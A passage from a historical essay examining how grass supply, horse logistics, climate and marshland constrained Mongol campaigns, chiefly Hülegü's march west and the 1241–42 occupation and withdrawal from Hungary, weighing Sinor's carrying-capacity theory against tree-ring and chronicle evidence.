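# How pasture, climate and terrain slowed the Mongol armies

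## How a Mongol army moved and what it took from the land

The Mongol empire began in 1206, when Chinggis Khan united the nomad peoples of Mongolia. Within three generations his family ruled from Korea to the Black Sea, under a senior ruler called the great khan. The core of their armies was mounted archers from herding families, who rode small horses raised on the open grassland of the steppe. Such an army could cross a continent without hauling grain for its animals, but it had to travel where and when grass grew. Mongol armies left Hungary in 1242, lost Syria in 1260, needed more than forty years to conquer southern China, and failed in Japan and in Đại Việt, the kingdom in what is now northern Vietnam. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to land and weather, and how much to politics, fortresses and the enemy.

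### Horses, herds and seasons

A Mongol soldier led several spare horses, or remounts, on campaign. *Climate and Environmental Context of the Mongol Invasion of Syria* (Di Cosmo, Wagner and Büntgen, 2021) puts the average at five horses per soldier. Ghazan, a later Mongol ruler of Iran, required each man to bring the same number for an invasion of Syria in 1299.

Mongol riders changed horses daily because a grown rider was too heavy for a pony to carry for long. A Mongol pony weighs around 600 pounds (270 kg), and the historian Smith (2007) estimates in *Hülegü Moves West* that it can carry about 17 per cent of that, or 102 pounds, over long periods. The Mongols therefore overloaded a pony for one day and then rested it. John of Plano Carpini, a friar who visited them in the 1240s, reported that they did not mount the same horse again for three or four days.

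Grazing set the length of the day's march. A pony that eats only grass needs hours to graze, so Smith allows eight hours for grazing, eight for sleep and about four for travel, which comes to about 16 miles at a walk of four miles an hour. Chinggis had his men ride with bridles off so that they could not tire their mounts by racing about.

A Mongol army could not practically have carried feed for its ponies. Smith's *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses* puts a pony's needs at 9.33 pounds of dry grass a day. A tumen, the Mongol unit of nominally 10,000 men, had 50,000 ponies at five per man, which ate about 467,000 pounds a day. A two-ox cart holds 1,000 to 1,500 pounds, so one day's feed would have filled between 300 and 470 carts, not counting feed for the oxen.

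Mongol soldiers could also bring livestock for food. A nomad family ordinarily lived off about 100 sheep or their equivalent in other stock, which the women and children tended, and spare ponies could be eaten too. But flocks needed a lot of grass. Smith counts five sheep as equal to one pony in grazing, so a tumen that brought its families and their million sheep needed five times the pasture of a tumen with ponies alone. Sheep also cannot cover more than two or three miles a day for long and still feed properly. For a distant war the Mongols therefore tended to leave families and flocks behind in base camps, which they called *a'urughs*, and to live on what they could requisition.

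Mongol campaigns therefore followed the seasons. Horses fattened on summer pasture, often high in the hills, and armies set out in autumn, when the animals were strongest, to fight until early spring. Winter on the steppe is dry enough that a horse can usually dig through the snow to grass, and armies could use frozen rivers as roads. In the Middle East, winter rains brought up new grass and filled the streams, and the heat that could kill a horse was gone. Marco Polo described the Mongols of the region spending summer in the Armenian highlands and moving to warmer country as the cold came on. Di Cosmo and colleagues see the same seasonal pattern in the advance on Baghdad, which began in November 1257 with horses fresh from mountain pasture.

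### Hülegü's march and the figure of 15 miles a day

A single rider with good horses could go a long way in a day. *Тахиййат*, a Russian collection of essays, reproduces a passage in which the traveller Tim Severin described modern Mongols keeping up a fast, jolting run for 20, 30 or even 50 miles. Armies on campaign went at a walk, and their average daily distance over months was lower still because it includes the days when they did not move.

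The march of Hülegü, a grandson of Chinggis, shows how large that difference could be. His brother Möngke, the great khan, sent him to destroy the Assassins, a Shia sect that held mountain castles across northern Iran, and the caliph in Baghdad. Earlier Mongol armies had failed to subdue either. Smith reconstructed the route by connecting the halting places that Persian chroniclers name and measuring between them along modern roads and maps, so the distances are estimates, though most of the dates are fairly firm.

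| Stage | Dates | Miles | Miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karakorum (central Mongolia) to Almalyk | October 1254 to about April 1255 | 1,675 | about 9 |
| Almalyk to Samarkand | late summer to September 1255 | 772 | start date unknown |
| Samarkand to the Oxus river | November 1255 to 1 January 1256 | 200 | 2.4–3.8 |
| Oxus to Shiburghan (Afghanistan) | January 1256 | 70 | about 7 |
| Shiburghan to Tun (eastern Iran) | spring to 4 May 1256 | 530 | start date unknown |
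| Tun to Bistam (north-central Iran) | about 20 May to 2 September 1256 | 697 | 6.6 |
| Bistam to Maymun Diz, the Assassins' headquarters | 2 September to 7 November 1256 | 400 | 6 |
| Qazvin to Dinavar | March to 26 April 1257 | 254 | about 8.5 |
| Hamadan to Baghdad | 10 November 1257 to 22 January 1258 | 349 | 4.8 |

The army covered a total of 4,947 miles in about 1,200 days, or roughly 4 miles a day. It moved a little faster up to Bistam, covering 3,944 miles in some 690 days, or just under 6 miles a day including all halts.

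Di Cosmo and colleagues give a much higher figure. They call the speed of advance modest, "on average about 15 miles per day", attribute it to long pauses, and cite Smith. This does not fit the dates, since at 15 miles a day Hülegü would have been outside Baghdad in eleven months. Even between halts, none of the rates in the table reaches 10 miles a day. Smith gives 15 to 16 miles a day for Mongol armies on an ordinary campaign, to show how slow Hülegü was by comparison. His examples are a raid through northern China in 1216–17 at 14 miles a day, Ghazan's Syrian campaign at 15.1, and the army that went west from Mongolia to the Volga in 1236 at nearly 17, though he has to assume that this last army set out in spring. So 15 miles a day is best read as the pace of cavalry on the move, with a full string of remounts and grass at the end of each day.

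The starting date is also uncertain. Of the two main Persian chroniclers, Juvaini has Hülegü set out in October 1253, while Rashid al-Din gives 1253 in one place and autumn 1254 in another. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Hulāgu Khan* also gives 1253, but Smith prefers 1254, as do Di Cosmo and colleagues. The earlier date would make the average even lower, at about 3 miles a day.

Encyclopaedia Iranica attributes Hülegü's slow pace to the size of the army "together with families and herds". The measured stages are evidence against herds as a general explanation, because an army moving with its sheep would have covered 2 or 3 miles a day, and Hülegü mostly went two or three times as fast. The chronicles also mention base camps that stayed behind at Almalyk and elsewhere. Some families did travel with the army, including two of Hülegü's wives and a thousand households of Chinese artillerymen. The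 artillerymen probably used ox-wagons, which also carried the tools and parts for their siege engines. Smith thinks the wagons alone would have kept the army below 10 miles a day. He also offers a guess that Hülegü took only three ponies per man to save grass, which would have cut a sensible day's march to about nine miles. This fits the faster stages rather well.

The halts in Hülegü's march matter more than its pace, and the need for grass explains only some of them. The army spent the summer of 1255 fattening its horses in the mountain pastures around Almalyk. In 1256 it stopped for a month at Ustuva, in north-eastern Iran, until the animals had eaten the hills and plain bare. A blizzard kept it at Shiburghan for the rest of one winter, and the heat of Iraq seems to have kept it moving between Tabriz and Hamadan for most of the summer of 1257. But it spent forty days at Samarkand on banquets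 and on collecting troops and supplies from the local governor, and another month at Kish, just beyond Samarkand, on summoning the vassal rulers of Iran. Hülegü was building his army as he went. By Smith's count of named commanders, he left Mongolia with little more than two tumens, including an advance force, and had five at Bistam and fifteen around Baghdad.

Conquest took even longer. Mongol armies captured Baghdad in February 1258, nearly thirty years after they first occupied pastures in Azerbaijan in 1229. Their attacks on the city in the 1230s and around 1242 had failed. Walls could make the riders' speed almost irrelevant. Maymun Diz surrendered twelve days after Hülegü reached it, but Girdkuh, another of the Assassins' castles, held out for fifteen years.

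### The grazing budget

The demand that an army made on the land comes down to two lines of arithmetic:

horses = soldiers × horses per soldier

land needed = horses × land per horse for the length of the stay

The land each horse needs depends on how much grass the pasture yields. Smith takes 534 pounds of dry grass per acre per year as typical of good Inner Asian pasture. At 9.33 pounds a day, a pony eats 280 pounds in thirty days, which is a year's growth on about half an acre. A full tumen with 50,000 ponies therefore needs about 26,000 acres, or 41 square miles (106 km²), for a month and six times that for half a year.

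If Hülegü had five tumens when he stopped at Ustuva, with five ponies per man, a month's grazing took about 205 square miles. With three ponies per man, it took 123. Di Cosmo and colleagues think he can hardly have had fewer than 120,000 soldiers and 600,000 horses, which would have needed around 490 square miles. No chronicler gives the army's size at departure. Their estimate relies on the size of an invasion force of 1219 and of the host that later surrounded Baghdad, which included troops who had been in the region for years. Smith's lower count assumes that each named commander led one tumen. The gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the method is, since any error in the number of soldiers produces a proportional error in the area of pasture.

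The yield is also uncertain. It assumes that the animals eat all of a year's growth, but an army that arrives in early spring finds much less. Hooves spoil some of the grass, and local herds have already eaten some. A pasture's carrying capacity, the number of animals it can feed over a given period without exhausting the grass, also falls if too many graze it at once. All of this increases the land needed, though requisitioned fodder reduces it. Hülegü had feed brought from districts north of the Iranian mountains, and Möngke had ordered flour and wine for every man along the route. If the budget shows a shortfall, the army had to move, split up, shed horses or find feed elsewhere, but other evidence is needed to show which it did.

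Water also limited where an army could graze its herds. Smith estimates that each pony needed at least five US gallons (19 litres) a day, or a quarter of a million gallons for a tumen. In dry country, the herds could therefore use only the grass within reach of a river or good wells.

### Spreading out to feed, closing up to fight

A single tumen could graze its horses without spreading out far. The 41 square miles it needed for a month, if they were all grass, would fit in a circle with a radius of less than four miles, and the men could gather within an hour or two. Fifteen tumens needed more than 600 square miles for a month, a circle with a radius of 14 miles, which put the outermost herds almost a full day's march from the centre. The true distances were greater, because pasture is patchy and armies stayed longer than a month. A commander who assembled a larger force to be safe in battle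 therefore had to scatter it further to keep its horses alive, which made it easier for an enemy to attack it piece by piece.

One way the Mongols dealt with the need for pasture was to keep their columns apart until the last moment. Hülegü sent his left wing, centre and right wing from Bistam towards Maymun Diz by different roads on a common timetable, while other contingents came round both sides of the Caspian Sea. Smith notes in *Тахиййат* that this gave the army access to more pasture, besides cutting off the enemy's escape.

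Möngke's envoys reserved the meadows from Karakorum to the Oxus for the army well in advance, and he moved the troops already stationed in Iran out of the way. According to Weapons and Warfare, their commander Baiju had to take his men into Anatolia to ease the pressure on the grasslands of western Iran. This need for grass started a war with the sultan there, who resisted the newcomers and lost a battle to them in October 1256.

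Once the columns had met, the army had little time. A siege was the worst thing for an army of this kind, because it held the horses in one place while the grass ran out. At Maymun Diz in November, the horses were already losing weight, the army could not get fodder nearby, and some of the generals wanted to put off the siege until the next year. Others advised going on, and Hülegü did. He was lucky that the castle stood within range of his catapults, unlike several of the Assassins' other strongholds.

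After a victory, the pressure on the land eased only if most of the army left. The Mongols usually invaded a country with far more soldiers than it could feed for long, broke organised resistance, and then withdrew all but a small garrison. Di Cosmo and colleagues borrow the term "tsunami strategy" for this pattern, which worked well where nobody was left to challenge the garrison.

### The rulers and the five theatres

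Ögedei, Chinggis's son and successor, was great khan when his nephew Batu led the invasion of Hungary. Möngke, another of Ögedei's nephews, took the throne in 1251 and soon afterwards gave commands to his brothers, Hülegü in the Muslim lands and Kublai in China. Möngke died in August 1259. Kublai won the struggle over the succession and directed the later wars in the east.

| Theatre | Dates | Mongol rulers | Result |
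|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 1241–42 | Ögedei; Batu in command | Withdrawal in spring 1242 |
| Syria | Late 1259 to September 1260 | Möngke, until his death; Hülegü in command | Main army left in spring; the Mamluks of Egypt beat the garrison at Ain Jalut |
| Southern Song China | 1235–1279, with long pauses | Ögedei, Möngke, Kublai | Conquest |
| Đại Việt | 1257–58, 1285, 1287–88 | Möngke, then Kublai | Withdrawal each time |
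| Japan | 1274, 1281 | Kublai | Both invasions failed |

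## Was there enough grass in Hungary?

Hungary looks the best suited of the five theatres to an army whose horses lived on grass. The Great Hungarian Plain, a lowland of about 110,000 km² in and around central and eastern Hungary, is the westernmost large grassland of the Eurasian steppe belt. Huns, Avars and Magyars had brought their herds to it from the east. The Mongols held it for about a year and then left. In 1972 the historian Denis Sinor proposed that they left because the plain could not feed their horses.

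### The campaign of 1241–42

Batu's armies had been fighting their way west since 1236, through the Volga region, the steppe north of the Black Sea and the Russian principalities. They entered Poland in February 1241 and Hungary in March, crossing the Carpathians by several passes. On 11 April Batu and his senior general, Sübe'etei, defeated the Hungarian king, Béla IV, at Muhi, about 160 km east of the Danube. Many of the fleeing Hungarians drowned in a nearby swamp, but Béla escaped and eventually reached the Adriatic coast.

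The Mongols then settled in on the plain. Rogerius, a churchman they took prisoner, describes a working administration whose meetings he attended. The Mongols let some peasants bring in the harvest, on condition that it went to the army, and had servants find shelter and fodder for the horses. They also killed huge numbers of people. *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42* (Laszlovszky, Pow and colleagues, 2018) finds that the buried coins and unburied bodies of those years cluster on the plain, especially in its centre and north-east.

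For nine months the army stayed east of the Danube, where Hungarian troops held the crossings. The river froze in the hard winter that followed, and early in 1242 the Mongols rode over the ice into Transdanubia, the part of Hungary west of the river. They failed to take the citadel of Esztergom, the town of Székesfehérvár and the monastery of Pannonhalma. The Mongol prince Qadan chased Béla to the coast but did not catch him. That spring the whole army left the kingdom, with the main body going through Serbia and Bulgaria. Batu did not reach the Volga until the end of 1243.

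### Sinor's calculation

In "Horse and Pasture in Inner Asian History" (1972), Sinor divided the plain's pasture by the land one horse needs for a year, then divided the resulting number of horses by the number each rider owned. He repeated the calculation with different figures in 1999. Pow compares the two versions in *Conquest and Withdrawal* (2020).

| | 1972 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing land | 24.7 million acres (100,000 km²) | 10.4 million acres (42,000 km²) |
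| Land per horse for a year | 120 acres | 25 acres |
| Horses the land could feed | 205,920 | 415,136 |
| Horses per rider | 3 | 5 |
| Riders the land could support | 68,640 | 83,027 |

Sinor believed that the Mongol army was larger than either result. In 1999 he supposed that 100,000 men had occupied Hungary, and several other historians have put Batu's army at between 120,000 and 140,000. These estimates are shaky. They go back partly to Friar Julian, who was told in Russia, shortly before the attack of 1237, that the Mongols had 135,000 soldiers of their own and 260,000 slaves. The historian Hansgerd Göckenjan took the two figures together as the strength of the whole empire and gave Batu about a third, or 130,000 men. That was for the entire western war, so fewer may have reached Hungary.

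Sinor was trying to explain more than the events of 1242. He estimated that Mongolia could graze over 2.5 million horse-sized animals, at least ten times as many as Hungary. He thought this explained why nomads did so much better against China than the Huns and Avars did in Europe, and why the Magyars, who stayed on the plain, gradually gave up nomadic life. This comparison does not depend on exact acreages. David Morgan, a leading historian of the Mongols, doubted Sinor's details but still found the theory much more satisfactory than its rivals.

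As an explanation of the 1242 withdrawal, though, the theory depends on Sinor's figures, which are its weak point. Between 1972 and 1999 his figure for the grazing land fell by more than half, his figure for the land each horse needed fell by about four-fifths, and he added two horses per rider. Yet the number of riders the land could support barely changed. Pow suspects that Sinor started with a number of riders below the usual estimates of the army's size and chose the other figures to fit. Sinor may instead have adopted newer figures from other people, since he introduces the 42,000 km² of grazing land with the words "It has been suggested". But even the 1999 figures hardly show a shortage. Sinor wrote that 100,000 men would have needed at least 400,000 horses, and by his figures the pasture could feed 415,136. He found a shortage only because he then counted five horses per man instead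 of four.

Only one passage from a contemporary writer directly supports Sinor. Thomas of Split, a churchman in Dalmatia, reported that Qadan brought only part of his force towards Split because there was not enough grass for all the horses. But this was in early March, in bitter cold, on a rugged strip of coast, so, as Pow objects, it is weak evidence about the grasslands of Hungary.

### The same argument about the Huns

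Historians have made a similar argument about the Huns, who moved the seat of their empire to the plain around 425. Lindner, in *Nomadism Horses Huns*, explains that steppe nomads could keep so much cavalry because a string of horses could graze freely on the open steppe and cost its owner little. That advantage would shrink on a smaller grassland. The blogger coolbert (2018) quotes a calculation, without naming its author, that puts the plain's pasture at 42,400 km² and its horses at 150,000, enough for only 15,000 cavalry at ten horses per rider. Its unnamed author concludes that the Huns soon fielded armies much like those of Rome.

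This works out at about 70 acres per horse, nearly three times what Sinor allowed in 1999 for almost the same area. Archaeology cannot settle which figure is better. The Huns rarely buried horses with their dead, and Bartosiewicz notes in *Ex Oriente equus* (2011) that archaeologists have published almost no Hun-period horse bones from Hungary.

Still, a fixed limit on how many horses the pasture could support makes more sense for the Huns than for Batu's army. A people that stays for a generation will lose its herds if they eat more than the grass produces each year. An army on campaign can graze a district bare and move to the next, even if this reduces the following year's grass, as long as it does not plan to be there.

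### How the answer depends on the inputs

Suppose that 130,000 soldiers came to Hungary with five horses each. At 25 acres per horse, their 650,000 horses would have needed 16.25 million acres of pasture for a year. That is about 65,800 km², or 60 per cent of the plain. If the Mongols could use only 42,000 km² of grass, they did not have enough for the herd. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

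| Change to the calculation | Land needed (km²) | Share of the plain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,800 | 60% |
| 100,000 soldiers instead of 130,000 | 50,600 | 46% |
| Three horses per soldier instead of five | 39,500 | 36% |
| Nine months instead of a year | 49,300 | 45% |
| 120 acres per horse, as Sinor had it in 1972 | 315,700 | 287% |
| 6.4 acres per horse, from Smith's grass yield | 16,800 | 15% |

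The estimate depends by far the most on how much land each horse needs. Sinor's 1972 figure of 120 acres per horse is almost nineteen times the one that follows from Smith's yield of 534 pounds of dry grass per acre. At 120 acres each, the herd would have needed nearly the whole Kingdom of Hungary, which covered about 330,000 km² including its forests and mountains. Since a large Mongol army spent a year there, Sinor's figure must be far too high, unless the army was a fraction of its usual estimated size. Sinor took it from a rule for a "fairly productive grass range", and Mongol ponies were small and needed less than most horses. *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* notes that such ponies could live on steppe grazing alone, while larger horses could not.

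Smith's yield, by contrast, is too high because it doesn't account for trampling and waste. Sinor's later figure of 25 acres lies between the two and seems reasonable, if rather cautious.

The area of usable pasture is harder to estimate. Parts of the plain were marsh, and others were village fields. The Mongols kept sheep in Hungary as well as horses, and surviving Hungarian livestock also had to eat. Sinor himself called it completely unrealistic to suppose that no other animals used the grass. However, his figure of 42,000 km² may be the area of the entire plain inside Hungary's borders after the First World War, including towns and ploughland, rather than the area of pasture. It almost exactly matches one published figure for that plain. If so, he left out more than half of the land that was open to the Mongols.

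A shorter stay reduces the total, but the season matters too, because most of a year's grass grows in spring and summer. Batu's army arrived in March 1241 with the whole growing season ahead of it, but then had to get through the winter on the grass left standing and any fodder it could seize.

### Later herds on the same land

Sinor's critics have compared his estimates with records of real herds. Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate of doubt*, cite a census of 1770–72 that recorded 13,500 cattle, 1,100 horses and 18,000 sheep on 200 km² of pasture near Debrecen, a town in the east of the plain. Counting five sheep as one horse, as Sinor did, gives 18,200 animals with about 2.7 acres each. They found a similar density in 1861 in six settlements that covered about 1 per cent of the plain and kept 30,593 cattle, 15,190 horses and 245,340 sheep. By the same count, and leaving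 out 26,100 pigs, that is nearly 95,000 animals with 2.9 acres each. At these densities, 650,000 horses would have fitted on about 7 per cent of the plain.

Pow, one of the co-authors, uses the same counts in his doctoral dissertation, and Laszlovszky and colleagues use them in their article, so the three works are not three separate tests. The counts also need to be interpreted carefully.

Debrecen's pasture seems almost too productive. Feeding even a pony on 2.7 acres would require about 1,250 pounds of dry grass per acre each year, more than twice what Smith gives for good Inner Asian pasture, and cattle eat more than ponies. Hungary is wetter than Mongolia, so its grass may well have grown that thickly. But a town could also feed its animals hay from other meadows in winter and graze them on stubble after the harvest. The Mongols could take some fodder from the villages, though they had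 killed or driven off many of the people who would have made hay for them.

The size of the pasture is also uncertain. By the eighteenth century Debrecen controlled about 920 km², or 1,437 km² with the land it rented. Pow follows the Hungarian historian István Balogh in placing the herds within the town's older boundary of 480 km², of which 170 to 200 km² was pasture. If Balogh is right, the high density figure holds. If the animals spent part of the year on the outlying land, they could have had up to 19.5 acres each, close to Sinor's 25.

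A more general objection concerns drainage. In *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'*, Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2017), who attribute the withdrawal partly to the wet weather of early 1242, call their critics' production figures anachronistic because extensive drainage from the eighteenth century onward turned Hungarian marshes into ploughland. This is a strong objection to the crop yields of 1921–2010 that Pinke and colleagues also used. It is weaker against the herd figures, because ploughing up land reduces grazing, and Pinke and colleagues cite evidence that spring floods had made the old pastures richer.

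There are also records from before the drainage. The town of Szeged had 25,000 cattle in 1577, within boundaries that Pow calls visibly quite small. In some years of the sixteenth century Hungary exported more than 200,000 cattle, mostly from the lowlands, and it must have kept many times that number to sustain those exports. In the mid-seventeenth century Kecskemét, another town on the plain, had up to 30,000 cattle on about 3,000 km². That is about 25 acres per animal, the same as Sinor's later figure. But the area was not all pasture, and the count leaves out any horses and sheep, so the pasture there must have fed more animals per acre than Sinor allowed.

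None of these places was typical. Officials kept good records of the cattle towns because they taxed the cattle trade, and those towns would have used every acre they could. The open land that Kecskemét rented had once held villages, so the plain may have had more grass in 1650 than in 1241, when people still lived and ploughed there. Pow accepts that land use and climate had changed and does not apply Debrecen's density to the whole plain, but he still thinks the plain could feed millions of livestock.

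A more cautious estimate is enough to answer Sinor. If the whole plain supported only one animal on every 25 acres, it could feed about 1.1 million. That would have been enough for Batu's 650,000 horses and more than 400,000 cattle, or their equivalent in sheep. The later herds suggest that a horse needed less than 25 acres, but they don't show how much of the plain was grass in 1241.

### What Béla told the pope

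The critics' best written evidence is a letter that Béla IV sent to Pope Innocent IV after the Mongols left. Pow dates it to 1247 or 1248, and Büntgen and Di Cosmo to 1250. Béla warned that the Mongols could settle their families and animals "marvelously well here", better than elsewhere. He added that Attila, whom he confused with the later king Totila, had come from the east and used Hungary as a base to subdue the west.

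Pow calls the letter "particularly damning" to any theory that Hungary did not suit the Mongols, because Béla wrote from experience. Büntgen and Di Cosmo reply that it was a political document with no bearing on the state of the country in spring 1242. The letter did have a political purpose. Béla wanted the pope to see Hungary as the gateway to Europe, and his case was more urgent if the country looked attractive to nomads. His experience was also limited, since he spent much of the occupation as a refugee.

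Even so, he is unlikely to have chosen this argument if people in Hungary knew that the Mongols had left because their horses were starving. By then he had settled large numbers of Cumans, a steppe people with herds, on the parts of the plain that the Mongols had emptied. So the letter is fairly good evidence that contemporaries thought the plain good for herds in ordinary years, but it cannot show how much grass was left after 650,000 horses had spent a year there.

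### What a fixed limit can explain

If the plain had a small carrying capacity, the Mongols should have run short of grass at a predictable time. By Sinor's 1999 figures, the plain's annual growth could feed 415,136 horses for a year, so 650,000 horses would have eaten it in less than eight months and 500,000 in ten. An army that began grazing in early April 1241 would then have run short between late November and the end of January. That timing would fit an army eager to cross the Danube to fresh pasture. It fits less well with a departure in spring, when new grass normally comes up, though horses weakened by winter might have needed that grass before they could travel.

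A shortage should also appear in the sources. Rogerius lived among the Mongols for much of the occupation, and other writers described the invasion in detail, but Pow finds almost nothing in their accounts about a lack of pasture. The exception is Thomas of Split's remark about the coast.

More seriously for Sinor, a shortage of grass would explain why the Mongols reduced their army in Hungary, but not why they left completely. By his own calculations, 68,640 or 83,027 riders could have stayed there year after year. Elsewhere the Mongols left a garrison behind when the main army withdrew. They could also have sent spare horses from Hungary to graze nearby. Wallachia, just south of the Carpathians, had stretches of steppe, and the far larger grasslands north of the Black Sea began at Hungary's eastern frontier. When the Mongols invaded Poland in 1287, they left their ailing horses to the east,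 near Volodymyr.

Another historian, Joseph Fletcher, doubted that the Mongols ever planned conquests by working out how many animals a country could feed, since they also took cavalry into the rice paddies of southern China and Vietnam. He may be right about their planning, but without enough grass their horses would starve even if they hadn't calculated how much they needed. The Mongols also failed in some of the places Fletcher cites, such as Vietnam and Japan.

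Grass probably limited how many horses Batu could keep in Hungary permanently, and it gave him a reason to prefer the Volga as his home. Pinke and colleagues argue that Hungary had better grass than the marshy country around his later capital, but from there his herds could spread over a much larger steppe. The Mongols occupied Hungary for a year, so the limit cannot have been low enough to prevent that. A limit that is the same every year also cannot explain why they left in the spring of 1242. Either the grass must have been unusually poor that spring, or something else must have changed.

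## Did wet weather drive the Mongols out of Hungary?

In 2016 Ulf Büntgen, a tree-ring specialist, and Nicola Di Cosmo, a historian of East Asia, proposed that a cold, wet start to 1242 turned much of the Hungarian plain into marsh and left the grass unusually poor that spring. In these conditions, they argued, a large cavalry army could neither feed its horses properly nor fight in its usual way. They called this the environmental hypothesis. It made the news around the world, and Pinke and colleagues, five researchers based in Hungary, published a rebuttal the following year.

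### From a fixed limit to one bad spring

The hypothesis is a chain of events:

1. The winter of 1241–42 was very cold and snowy. The Danube froze, and the Mongols crossed it into Transdanubia.
2. The snow and ice then melted. Together with heavy rain, the meltwater soaked the flat, poorly drained soils of the lowlands.
3. Grass came up late and on less land, when the horses were already weak from the winter. Mud slowed the riders and made it harder for commanders to bring their scattered troops together.
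4. Several sieges failed, partly because the attackers could not cross the wet ground. Food ran short too, since the war had emptied the villages and bad weather had made farming harder.
5. The army could no longer hold the country, so it left.

Sinor treated the plain's carrying capacity as constant, but in the wet-weather explanation it changes from year to year and even from month to month. This avoids the objection based on later herds, because their numbers don't show how much grass was growing in March.

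A rough calculation shows why a few weeks could matter. It uses the same 650,000 horses as before and Smith's figure for the yearly yield of grass. If 5 per cent of the year's growth is up by late March, the whole herd needs about 27,600 km² for a month's grazing, or a quarter of the plain. If cold or standing water holds the growth to 2 per cent, it needs 68,900 km², or 63 per cent. The 5 and 2 per cent figures are only illustrative, and the horses could also eat dead grass from the previous year and any fodder the army had seized. But an army could plausibly run short of grazing in March on land that would easily feed its horses over a full year.

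Büntgen and Di Cosmo are less clear about how much the weather mattered. They write in one place that the conditions "arguably contributed" to the decision to leave, and in another that the conditions forced the Mongols out. The press release from Büntgen's institute in Switzerland, WSL, makes the stronger claim in its title, *How climate forced the Mongols to leave Hungary in 1242*, and includes the sub-heading "Army stuck in mud". Showing that the weather contributed requires only some evidence that it made things harder for the Mongols, but showing that it forced them out also requires evidence that they would have stayed if the spring had been dry.

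### What the tree rings can show

A tree in a climate with cold winters adds one ring a year. High in the mountains, the ring's width depends mostly on summer warmth, while in drier places it depends more on water. Specialists match the pattern of wide and narrow rings across many living and dead trees to date each ring to a calendar year. They then compare recent rings with modern weather records and use the relationship to estimate the weather of earlier centuries.

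Büntgen and Di Cosmo compared five temperature records, from northern Scandinavia, the Polar Urals, the Altai, the Romanian Carpathians and the Austrian Alps. Only the Carpathian and Alpine records track summer temperatures in Hungary and the countries around it. They show four warm summers in a row, from 1238 to 1241, and then a sharp cooling in 1242. Maps that combine many records also show cool summers in the region from 1242 to 1244. The matching drought maps show that most of Europe from Spain to the Baltic was unusually dry in 1241, and that part of central Europe was exceptionally wet in 1242.

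The main difficulty is that the temperature estimates cover June to August, but the Mongols left in spring. The 1242 tree ring therefore mostly grew after they had gone, and a cold summer can follow a mild spring. The drought maps are a little more useful. They also describe the summer, but they use an index of soil moisture, which a wet spring can affect because soil holds water for months. But a single summer value cannot show whether the rain fell in March or June.

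The location of the wet weather is also a problem for this explanation. On the maps, the exceptional wetness of 1242 covers southern Poland, most of the Czech lands, western Slovakia, eastern Austria and north-western Hungary, including Pannonhalma, one of the places the Mongols failed to take. It does not reach the centre and east of the Great Hungarian Plain, where the army had spent most of the occupation. The land south and east of the wet area was dry. Rivers could have carried floodwater from the wet region down to the plain, and melting mountain snow would have added to it, but Büntgen and Di Cosmo have no record of river levels for that spring. If only the west was waterlogged, the Mongols could have gone back across the Danube to the pastures they had used the year before.

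Newer work has not filled this gap. In *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, Yue, Chen and colleagues, including Büntgen (2025), reconstructed summer moisture on the East European Plain, the lowland of European Russia and its neighbours, for every year from 943 to 2019. They found that the nine years from 1230 to 1238 were among the driest in that record. They think that drought weakened the farming societies in the Mongols' path and hardened the ground for cavalry. They also write that the retreat of 1242 came in a period of abundant rain, but for this they rely on earlier reconstructions from elsewhere. Their own tree-ring data come from Russia and again reflect summer moisture. Their comparisons between regions use ten-year averages, which cannot show a single wet spring.

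### The weather that people wrote down

The evidence for the most important months comes from chronicles and letters. *Weather Events During the First Tartar Invasion in Hungary (1241-42)* (Kiss 2000) collects 41 relevant reports from Hungary, Dalmatia and the rest of Europe. Only seven describe the weather directly, while 24 are about hunger. The table lists the most useful reports alongside the tree-ring results.

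| Date | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1241 | Heat in the Hungarian camp at Muhi | Rogerius |
| Summer 1241 | Warm and dry | Tree rings |
| 4 January 1242 | Danube said to have been frozen since Christmas | Letter from an abbot in Vienna |
| 19 January 1242 | Mongols still east of the Danube | Letter from Béla IV to the pope |
| 2 February 1242 | Mongols across the frozen river and attacking Transdanubia | Letter from Hungarians to the pope |
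| Soon after 2 February 1242 | Sudden thaw in the marshes at Székesfehérvár | Rogerius |
| Early March 1242 | Hard frost and too little grass on the way to Split | Thomas of Split |
| Summer 1242 | Cold, and very wet in the north-west | Tree rings |
| October 1242 | Frost in Austria | Austrian chronicle |

The cold winter is well attested. Five reliable sources mention the frozen Danube, and the ice was thick enough to carry an army and its animals. Rogerius wrote that the river had not frozen like that for many years, but solid ice was common in later centuries. Kiss cites figures for Budapest, where it formed in 68 per cent of winters between 1819 and 1890, and 43 per cent between 1900 and 1956. Engineering works and pollution affected the later figure, so the comparison with the Middle Ages is only approximate. She concludes that the winter was colder than average, but that the written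 sources are not enough to determine how severe it was.

The frost helped the Mongols. As the Danube began to freeze, the Hungarian troops who held the crossings went out every day to break up the ice. Once it was too thick to break, the Mongols rode across. Laszlovszky and colleagues see this as the one clear case in which the weather was decisive during the invasion. The crossing doesn't contradict the environmental hypothesis, which begins with the same frost, but it means the hypothesis depends on what happened after the freeze.

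The evidence for the thaw is much weaker. Only Rogerius mentions the melting at Székesfehérvár. Thomas of Split gives him some indirect support by writing that the swamp protected the town, which it could not have done if it was still frozen hard. Thomas also reported severe frost further south about a month later. Kiss thinks this frost may have reached south-western Hungary. If so, the thaw interrupted a long winter and was not the start of a wet spring.

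Thomas is the only writer who reports a shortage of grass, and he attributes it to frost. A late, cold spring would fit his account better than a flooded one. None of the reports that Kiss collected describes heavy rain or waterlogged pasture on the plain in the weeks before the army left.

Büntgen and Di Cosmo also overinterpret some passages. They take the shelter and fodder that the Mongols had servants prepare in 1241 as a sign that winter came early, but anyone who expected to spend a winter in Hungary would have done the same. They use the heat at Muhi as evidence of a warm spring, but Kiss points out that the camp may have been hot just because it was crowded. She adds that the swamps beside the river at Muhi were impassable at the time. So there was deep marsh on the edge of the plain in April 1241 as well, after several dry summers, and the Mongols won their greatest victory in Europe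 next to it.

### Marshes, mud and the failed sieges

Büntgen and Di Cosmo rely on two sieges to show that wet ground stopped the Mongols. According to Rogerius, the Mongols failed to take Székesfehérvár because the snow and ice were about to melt. At Trogir, on the Dalmatian coast, Qadan could not reach the walls because the mud in front of them was too deep.

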